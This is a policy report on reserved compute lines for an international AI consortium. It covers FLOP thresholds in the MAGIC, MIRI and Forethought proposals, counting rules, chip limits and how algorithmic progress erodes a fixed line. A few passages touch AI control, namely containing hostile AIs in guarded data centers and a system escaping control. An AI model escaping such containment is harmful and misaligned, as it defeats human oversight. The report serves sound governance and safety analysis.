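# Designing successive reserved capability lines for frontier AI development

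## What a reserved line is and why it would move

A reserved line is a proposed legal limit on the development of artificial intelligence. Companies, universities and states may build AI systems below the line under whatever ordinary rules apply to them, but only one international body, the consortium, may build anything above it. No such body exists, and the idea so far appears only in draft treaties, policy papers and scenarios. Most of those documents treat the line as something that will have to move. Raising it allows everyone else, the outside developers, to do work that was previously reserved for the consortium. Each decided change to the line is called an increment.

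The people who propose such a consortium mostly worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work humans do, and superintelligence, which would surpass humans at all of it. They fear that developers racing one another will build such a system before anyone knows how to control it, and they want the consortium to end the race while allowing research to continue.

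### Some terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text, code or images and adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Developers usually begin with one very large training run, then do further rounds, called post-training, that teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems or use software tools. Inference means running the finished model to get answers.

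Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a thousand H100s running at half that speed would need a little over three weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure this report uses often.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves as researchers find better methods and data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

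### The MAGIC proposal

The clearest early proposal for an exclusive consortium with a numerical line was *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023). It proposed that only one institution in the world be allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and suggested setting the line at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Outside the institution, the scheme would control AI development through chips and data centers. Signatory states would ban larger training runs on their territory and require cloud-computing companies, which rent out the machines that most AI developers use, to refuse them. The states would check one another's enforcement. Over time, they would also keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The scheme targets compute because chips, unlike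 algorithms or datasets, are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

Staff at the facility would begin with models about as powerful as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within bounds. They would move to a more capable design only after proving the current one safe. If they could not prove it, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The facility would have no connection to the internet, and researchers would undergo background checks and work in separate compartments. Member states would share the benefits. The earliest would probably be scientific results from specialized systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

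Everyone else could continue to work on specialized AI during the moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples. The prediction is that such systems would stay below the compute limit. The rule doesn't exempt them, since a limit in FLOP applies to a cancer detector just as it does to a chatbot.

In the same month, one of the three authors published a fuller version for governments attending Britain's AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) set two limits. Only MAGIC could develop AI above a "moratorium threshold", again initially 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes that threshold a reserved line in the full sense. Between it and a lower "danger threshold", companies could go ahead if they convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, MAGIC would have no say. The original MAGIC paper describes a similar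 middle zone in a footnote, but requires only reporting, audits and closer monitoring there. A monitored band is a zone of this lighter kind, where outsiders may train AI but must declare their runs and let someone monitor them.

Miotti described 10²⁴ FLOP as about the size of ChatGPT, the best-known AI product of 2023, so the proposal would have barred OpenAI from building larger models.

### Why the line would move

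There are three reasons to move a reserved line, even though a fixed one would be simpler to write and enforce. One of them is a reason to lower the number.

Access is the most obvious reason to move a line. A line set too low delays safe and useful work, and one set too high lets somebody build AGI outside the consortium. Miotti names both errors but uses "too low" and "too high" the other way round, apparently to refer to strictness. At the start, nobody knows where a given level lies between the two. As the consortium builds systems at that level and learns what they do and which safeguards hold, the case for keeping others away from it may weaken. Scher and colleagues list conditions under which governments might lift the limits in their draft: a field of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems for years, expert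 consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution. These conditions are for lifting the restrictions as a whole, but a consortium could apply similar tests to one level at a time to decide each increment.

Another reason to raise the line is to limit the monopoly, which even its advocates dislike. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors an international project with at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. A sole developer could pause for a few months at a critical moment without losing a race, and would find it easier to protect its model weights from theft. The note also lists two disadvantages compared with well-regulated private development: concentration and abuse of power, and less innovation. Hausenloy and colleagues make a concession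 similar to the second, that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed facility. To address these concerns, Forethought's draft treaty requires members to replace the interim arrangement with a definitive one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. A rising line would instead shrink the monopoly gradually, starting with the least capable reserved systems, and members could stop if a step turned out badly.

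The last reason to move the line is that new techniques let developers do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an outside developer held to a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can after two years build what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore say that MAGIC should *lower* its threshold over time, and Miotti would have MAGIC update it as new techniques appear.

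This makes "raising the line" ambiguous. It could mean raising the nominal line, which is the FLOP figure in the rule, or raising effective compute, which is that figure multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Suppose the consortium halves the nominal line in a year when efficiency triples. The nominal line is tighter, but outside developers end the year with one and a half times the effective compute they had before. To keep their effective compute constant, the consortium would have to cut the nominal line by two thirds.

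### What a reserved line is not

Existing AI rules already contain thresholds that resemble reserved lines. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes as a trigger for legal coverage. A developer who crosses it takes on extra duties but may continue training, whereas a reserved line removes that permission. The two kinds of threshold can also be set at different amounts of compute. For example, a planned run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be below the European threshold but well above the line that Miotti proposed.

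AI companies set their own thresholds in documents often called responsible scaling policies. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once the results reach a level it has defined. Miotti objected in 2023 that these policies presume a model safe until testers show otherwise, and that a company could set its promises aside if it judged a competitor dangerous enough. Such a threshold binds only the company that wrote it, and no one else gains an exclusive right when the company reaches it.

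The policy most similar to a reserved line is a general ban. The MIRI draft would prohibit everyone from training above a fixed FLOP limit, with no exempt institution. The most basic dispute about reserved lines is whether any institution should be exempt.

### Is the line either needless or insufficient?

Miotti also drafted a treaty to put a global compute cap into effect. The treaty text has no exemption for MAGIC, although the policy paper does, and when the draft was discussed online, one commenter argued that the exemption would be a very bad idea. The commenter reasoned that the whole case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is surely harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and nothing justifies stopping them. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, then exceeding it is not safe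 for MAGIC either, because a system that escapes control is dangerous no matter who built it. The commenter added that, politically, people can accept that a thing is too dangerous for anyone, but will not accept that it is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group.

The dilemma holds only if danger depends solely on the size of the training run. With other technologies, danger plainly also depends on where and how the work is done. States confine work on some lethal pathogens to high-containment laboratories, because a virus that would be unsafe to handle in a garage can be handled safely there.

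Suppose governments will tolerate some small probability of disaster. Let A be the largest training run that a competing company could carry out within that tolerance, and B the largest that the consortium could. According to the objection, A equals B, so there is nothing worth reserving. If the consortium is more careful in ways that lower the risk, B is larger than A, and the reserved line should be set at A. The consortium should then have its own limit at B.

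So is B larger than A? Advocates point to three differences.

- **Security.** A sealed facility makes it harder for a thief to take a model's weights and strip out the safeguards, or for a model to leak by accident.
- **Oversight.** *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint. Outside developers could adopt this too, but they would be checking themselves.
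- **Racing pressure.** Miotti argues that with a global cap in force, MAGIC's researchers could study powerful systems without a rival forcing the pace.

I would expect the security and oversight arguments to hold up reasonably well for systems not much beyond human ability.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development, relies on the same kind of containment in its 2026 plan for slowing AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says that guarded data centers with very narrow outgoing connections, constant monitoring and regular attempts to break their security could contain AIs as capable as top human experts, even if they were hostile. It adds that these measures would not control a true superintelligence. Scher and colleagues go further, saying that nobody, including international bodies, knows how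 to align advanced AI to human values.

The racing argument depends on who joins the consortium. Forethought would not include China among the founding members, and acknowledges that leaving it out could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought also wants the consortium to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down later. Such a consortium might reach dangerous capability levels sooner than its competitors would have.

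Research results can also get out. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that if MAGIC found ways to get the same ability from smaller models, and those methods spread, others could use them to make the largest models much more capable. That would lower A while the consortium was raising B.

The reply therefore justifies the reserved line only over a middle range, where careful handling makes an otherwise unacceptable risk acceptable. Nobody has measured how wide that range is. Beyond it, the commenter is right, and the consortium should not be building either.

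### The missing sequence

None of the proposals discussed here contains a full sequence of reserved lines, with a level for each step and a rule for reaching the next, and neither do AI Futures Project's two plans. The MAGIC paper and Miotti give a starting figure and say it should change. The MIRI draft allows its limits to change but doesn't name later ones, and Forethought's treaty says its compute threshold might vary over time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a cap, which could rise, on the AI models that companies may use for AI research, but it gives no schedule of levels. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes closest to a sequence. In that plan, the United States and China raise a shared capability ceiling together, but ordinary companies train models under the ceiling and no consortium works above it.

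Writing the missing sequence requires four choices. The first is the unit. Inspectors can count FLOP before and during a run, whereas capability is closer to what people fear but is fully apparent only once a model exists. The second is the starting level, on which the published figures differ a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MAGIC paper to 10²⁷ in Forethought's treaty. The third is the pace. Moving slowly is also risky, because the agreement may collapse before it has achieved anything. The fourth is who decides each increment. Miotti and Forethought both give that power to the consortium, which loses part of its monopoly each time it votes to raise the line.

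## Lines drawn by training compute

Governments would probably prefer to draw a reserved line around dangerous abilities, but testers can measure those only once a model exists. Before training starts, developers can calculate the total compute in FLOP from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains the thresholds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, gives this as the reason for limiting FLOP instead of capability.

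Outsiders can also check the total training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a cloud company can confirm a customer's compute use without revealing the customer's technical secrets. Cost rises with compute, so a FLOP limit mostly doesn't affect universities and small firms.

Compute tracks capability too, though only roughly. Researchers have found that, with similar methods and data, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen falls predictably as training compute increases. These relationships are called scaling laws. Particular abilities are harder to forecast. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Early versions could barely add or multiply, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

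### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 shows what compute limits look like as treaty rules. Its limits apply to everyone, but a treaty founding a consortium could use the same numbers for outside developers and exempt the consortium. Scher and colleagues propose the following:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. This lower limit is mainly for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect.
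- Between 10²² FLOP and those limits, developers may train only with approval and under monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

To train a model in the monitored band, developers must hand over their training code, data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. That body may also authorize exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

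The chip limit is there to make the training limit enforceable. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the largest cluster that may escape monitoring has a top speed of

16 × 990 × 10¹² = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

At that speed, the cluster would need 63 million seconds, or about 730 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations. It would need 73 days to reach the post-training limit and 7.3 days to reach the bottom of the monitored band.

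Those times assume that the chips never wait for data or for one another. At 50 percent use, the 730-day run would take four years. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent use and still get two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Either run would be far too long by commercial standards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, since a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. In nine months, 16 H100s at full speed would reach about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

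The chip limit protects the 10²⁴ line fairly well and the lower lines badly. Someone with a hidden cluster small enough to be legal could enter the monitored band within days and break the post-training limit in a few months. Scher and colleagues accept the first risk because they think training on such a small scale is probably harmless. They could hardly set the chip limit much lower. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and although authorities can easily find a site with 100,000 chips, they might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16.

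Large facilities pose the opposite problem, because counting their chips would reveal almost nothing about whether the owner had broken the limit. The biggest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At full speed, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes. Inspectors at such a site would have to know what the chips are doing.

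### Counting the operations

A limit in FLOP also needs a rule for what to count, and *The role of compute thresholds* notes that no agreed standard exists. One question is how to count operations in different number formats. Chips can store a model's numbers in 16, 8 or even 4 bits each, and they work faster but less precisely on shorter numbers. Under the MIRI draft, developers would calculate both the raw number of operations and the equivalent number in the 16-bit format (FP16), then use the higher figure, so an 8-bit operation would count in full. A 32-bit operation would presumably count double, if the conversion follows the length of the numbers, as it does in the draft's measure of chip speed.

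The researcher David Dalrymple has proposed his own pair of compute limits, which would rise slightly every day, and he weights operations differently. His unit, the "standard FLOP", is meant to reflect how much each operation contributes to training. A 4-bit multiplication counts as 0.7 standard FLOP, an 8-bit one as 1.0, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. These weights are negotiable, and Dalrymple suggests basing them on training runs that differ only in number format. A run of 10²⁴ 4-bit operations would be exactly at the MIRI limit but would count as only 7 × 10²³ standard FLOP.

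Format changes the total by tens of percent in most cases. What developers must include in the total matters far more.

Fine-tuning means training a finished base model further. Scher and colleagues treat any new training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, and count only the new FLOP. They do this because governments can't undo past training but can try to prevent large additions to it. In mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. However, the draft's articles on definitions and training apply limits to each run separately and give no rule for adding up successive post-training runs. A developer might split a big job into several runs of just under 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors would have to notice the split and refuse it.

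Synthetic data raises a similar question, since developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative compute, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, left it out.

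In distillation, a closely related technique, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" and so becomes more capable than its own training compute would have made it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. A full count of the compute would include training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs. The MIRI draft's articles on training contain no rule for the teacher or for synthetic data. Inspectors would see the data used in a monitored run and could object to it, but they would not see runs below 10²² FLOP.

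Dalrymple would count all the computation in a training run's causal history back to September 2021. This includes the training of any base model and of any model that may have written some of the data, as well as whatever went into those models.

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules' totals differ. A developer downloads a base model that someone trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the agreement. It uses 10²² FLOP to generate training text with a second model and 5 × 10²² FLOP for fine-tuning. The second model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Ignoring number formats, the totals are as follows.

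| Counting rule | What the developer includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The new fine-tuning | 5 × 10²² |
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training of the base model | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| EU recital, read literally | Base model, generated text and fine-tuning | 4.06 × 10²⁴ |
| Dalrymple | All of these, plus training of the second model | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

The highest total is nearly 300 times the lowest. If the line were set at 10²⁴ FLOP, the project's legality would depend on which rule was used.

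Dalrymple's rule would help a consortium by adding its FLOP to the total of any outside developer who trained on its models' answers, which would put that developer over the limit at once. Otherwise, outside developers could get some of the benefit of reserved compute this way while formally staying below the line. But the rule would be very hard to comply with. The web now contains a lot of text that people produced with chatbots, and a developer who trained on a recent copy of it might have to add the training compute of every one of those chatbots. Dalrymple offers a safe harbor to developers who start from random weights and use only data that provably existed before September 2021, but this would limit outside developers who wanted legal certainty to data more than five years old.

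### What the count misses

Heim and Koessler would exclude post-training compute from the count. They pointed out in 2024 that post-training usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, that scaling laws described only pre-training, and that many different companies fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. They acknowledged that post-training techniques could improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5- to 20-fold would.

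Reasoning models have since made that exclusion hard to defend. Developers train these models, mostly by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model that was probably built on it. On a set of graduate-level science questions the score rose from 48 to 77 percent, and on hard competition mathematics from 50 to 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. Had OpenAI spent the same amount on more pre-training, the article says, the scores would hardly have moved. (Part of the gain came from letting o1 think longer when it answered, so the training doesn't deserve all the credit.)

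The numbers are better known for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1-Zero model went from about 10 percent to 71 percent on a mathematics competition during reasoning training that used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Scher and colleagues put the pre-training of that base model, DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the reasoning training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about six times MIRI's post-training limit. A separate, lower limit on post-training therefore catches some of what a single limit would miss, but it would not catch a more efficient method that achieved the same result with 10²³ FLOP.

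Adding pre-training and post-training compute together doesn't solve this, because the sum treats every FLOP as equally useful. Trend data also suggest that FLOPs are not equally useful. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute for leading language models growing about fivefold a year since 2020. Its capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but only if one excludes the experiments that led up to the final run.

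A count of training compute leaves out inference compute. A developer can get more from a finished model by having it reason for longer, attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or run as several copies at once. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ when it can use enough inference compute. These figures are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right for some tasks, a developer could stay at the MIRI limit and, on those tasks, match a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. Tools can also improve performance without further training. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind article shows that OpenAI's o3 did much better on a test when it could use them.

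*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure meant to track performance should include inference. That is hard to do in a reserved line. Training ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, and for a popular model it can use many times more compute than training did. A limit on total inference would therefore apply to a harmless chatbot with a hundred million users. A limit on inference per task makes more sense, but enforcing it would require someone to monitor individual requests. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen already had a basis in commercial technology, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and states are among the outside developers that a reserved line has to bind.

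The MIRI draft mostly does not restrict inference. Its chip limit slows anyone who runs models in secret, but owners of declared facilities may keep running existing models at any scale. Scher and colleagues say inference controls would have to be more invasive, and they want governments to halt training before anyone builds a model that would require them.

### The proposed lines and today's models

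The published lines lie on both sides of most current models. The table puts them in order alongside some estimates of training compute.

| Training FLOP | Rule or proposal | Models near this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Start of MIRI's monitored band | |
| 10²³ | MIRI's post-training limit | |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's training limit; initial line for MAGIC | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
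| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act threshold for extra duties | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting threshold in the revoked US order | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
| 10²⁷ | Threshold in Forethought's draft treaty | Possibly GPT-6 Astra |

The estimates for Anthropic's two Claude models come from Epoch AI, which marks its Opus 4 estimate as speculative. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger ones have almost certainly happened since. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips, but gave no FLOP figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic,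 and OpenAI used 40 percent of that speed for three months, the run used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The duration and the rate of use are guesses, so the true number could easily be twice or half as large.

A line at 10²⁴ FLOP would be far below current frontier training runs. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs only around a million dollars. Most companies that train general-purpose models from scratch would have to stop or shrink their runs. The institute defends the low number by comparing the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, and the institute admits that even 10²⁴ is a gamble. It also expected that any agreement would take a year or two to come into effect, and that better methods would get more capability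 from each FLOP in the meantime.

A line at 10²⁷ FLOP, by contrast, would leave nearly every model released so far to outside developers and reserve roughly the next generation, unless some laboratory has already passed it. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is growing quickly. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. A consortium that drew its line at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to decide what to do about all of them. The MIRI draft would let people keep using models from before the agreement, which is the only realistic option for models with public weights. A low line on new training would therefore not return AI capabilities to their 2023 level.

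### Compute as a first filter

Some critics think compute is too poor a proxy to build rules on. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, argues that developers already try to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so. It adds that if regulators keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, smaller firms will soon reach the same abilities while staying below it, but if regulators leave it fixed, it will gradually cover much of the industry.

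*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* adds that reasoning methods are breaking the link between scale and ability, and that more companies may reach the frontier as a result. The essay also warned in 2025 that pre-training might be reaching its limits. That warning has held up less well, since training compute has kept growing and OpenAI's most advanced model of September 2026 came from its largest training run. The best models still seem to need large amounts of compute, although a model trained with less is no longer certain to be weak.

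The usual reply to the critics is that compute should serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold to select models, then have evaluators test what those models can do. The test results, rather than the FLOP count, would generally determine which safeguards the developer needs. *The role of compute thresholds* takes the same view. This is a good answer for a law like the EU's, because if the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses only some time and money on tests.

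This answer is weaker for a reserved line, because the ban can stop a developer from training a model that would have been harmless, and no test follows that could correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports the monitored band much better than it supports the ban above it. The case for the ban has to rest on timing. If the danger begins when the model exists, testing it afterward is too late, and nobody has found a better number than training compute to check beforehand.

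Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary. A consortium could meet that condition by testing its own models just above the line before each increment. The tests would have to cover more than the model as it leaves training, because outside developers could add tools, further post-training and as much inference as they could afford.

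## How better algorithms erode a compute line

A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. A consortium that controls capability through compute therefore has to know how fast algorithms are improving and lower the limit to match.

Let C be the nominal line and suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor a each year. After t years:

- If nobody changes the number, outside developers have C × aᵗ of effective compute.
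- To hold their effective compute at its starting level, the consortium must cut the nominal line to C ÷ aᵗ.
- To let their effective compute grow by a chosen factor g each year, it must set the nominal line at C × (g/a)ᵗ.

When g equals a, the nominal compute line stays fixed. A consortium that can't agree on a new number therefore lets the effective line rise at the full rate of algorithmic progress.

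If a line is set at 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), then after two years the unchanged line permits 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. If the consortium instead wants effective compute to double each year, reaching 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period, it has to cut the line to about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half the original figure.

Low lines run out of room. Holding the effective level of a 10²⁴ line means cutting it to 10²² FLOP after

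ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

Monitoring fails at about that point, since an undeclared cluster as large as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft allows could finish such a run in about a week. MIRI set the bottom of its monitored band at 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If the whole band moved down with the line, its lower edge would be at 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed reaches in 28 hours. Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continues alongside the algorithmic gains, matching a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost roughly $2,000 after 4.2 years.

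At the same rate, a line at 10²⁷ FLOP would take about ten and a half years to fall to 10²², so the consortium could keep correcting it for much longer.

If the estimate of a is wrong, the error compounds. Suppose the consortium follows the doubling plan assuming that a is 3, but it is actually 10. After two years, outside developers have 11 times as much effective compute as planned, and after four years they have more than 120 times as much.

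### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The method assumes that all developers at a given moment have equally good algorithms and data, which is false and could bias the estimate substantially in either direction.

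Newer estimates cover more recent models, and most are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with compute divided by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

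The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models in three families. One family alone implies a factor of 4, and another implies 20. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) made a similar comparison within two model families, measuring capability by the length of tasks a model can complete, and found a factor of about 3.5.

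MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. For each level of capability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is 60. One commenter on the full version of the post thought that drops of 16 to 26 times were believable for the cost of reaching a test score, but overstated progress in algorithms.

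Catch-up is close to the kind of progress that would erode a reserved line, since outside developers would be following a path that the consortium, or an earlier company, had already taken. But some catch-up comes from distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that researchers typically count only the student model's training compute, so the teacher's contribution is counted as an efficiency gain. Outside developers without access to a stronger model would catch up more slowly. The consortium would therefore influence *a* itself by deciding whether outsiders could use its models.

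After reviewing these and other estimates, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10. The guess covers all training, including post-training, where the data are especially limited.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years for a corrected line to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.2 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 2–40× | 3.7 |
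| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 |

(The ranges in the first two rows are the ones in Epoch AI's review.)

Other figures fall near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3 that researchers derived from falling prices.

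Numbers like these can't support a four-year schedule, so the consortium would do better to measure a directly. Each year it could train a model at the line, using the best methods outsiders have, and then train models with less compute until it found the amount that just matched the previous year's result. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is a, measured at the one scale that matters for the rule. An international body could easily afford each run at a 10²⁴ line. The runs would be expensive at 10²⁷, though a consortium doing research above the line might need many of them anyway.

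### Gains that depend on scale

Another reason to measure a at the line is that a may vary with the size of the training run, while the formulas use one value for all sizes.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced the historical gains. The team removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, such as better data, still left the total below a factor of 100, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

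Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in how methods behave at different sizes. The transformer, the architecture that nearly all current language models use, replaced the older LSTM after 2017. The researchers trained both at increasing sizes and found that the transformer's error fell more steeply as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

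If the LSTM's error falls with compute as C^(−α) and the transformer's as C^(−β), with β larger than α, then switching to the transformer reduces the compute needed for the same error by a factor proportional to C^(1−α/β), which grows with C. Researchers call such an improvement scale-dependent.

On this account, total progress from 2012 to 2023 was perhaps 20-fold for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about 3,360-fold for someone with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical size of a notable model in 2023. Even the larger figure is only 2.1-fold a year. Two changes account for 88 percent of that larger gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new inventions came from developers benefiting more from a few old ones as they trained with more compute.

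This helps a low line. Outside developers held at 10²⁴ FLOP cannot gain efficiency by scaling up, so their a would include only new methods and data that help at that scale. It could therefore be well below the published estimates, which all come from years when compute was growing fast. The nominal line would then need smaller cuts, and inspectors could check compliance with it for longer.

Some algorithms yield larger efficiency gains at larger scales, which is a problem for high lines and for increments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. In a milder case, a method might multiply efficiency by 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP and by 100 at 10²⁷. If the consortium then raised the line from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, outside developers would gain a factor of 10,000 in effective compute,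 ten times the nominal increase. The consortium could not tell how large an increment really was without knowing which methods would work better with more compute.

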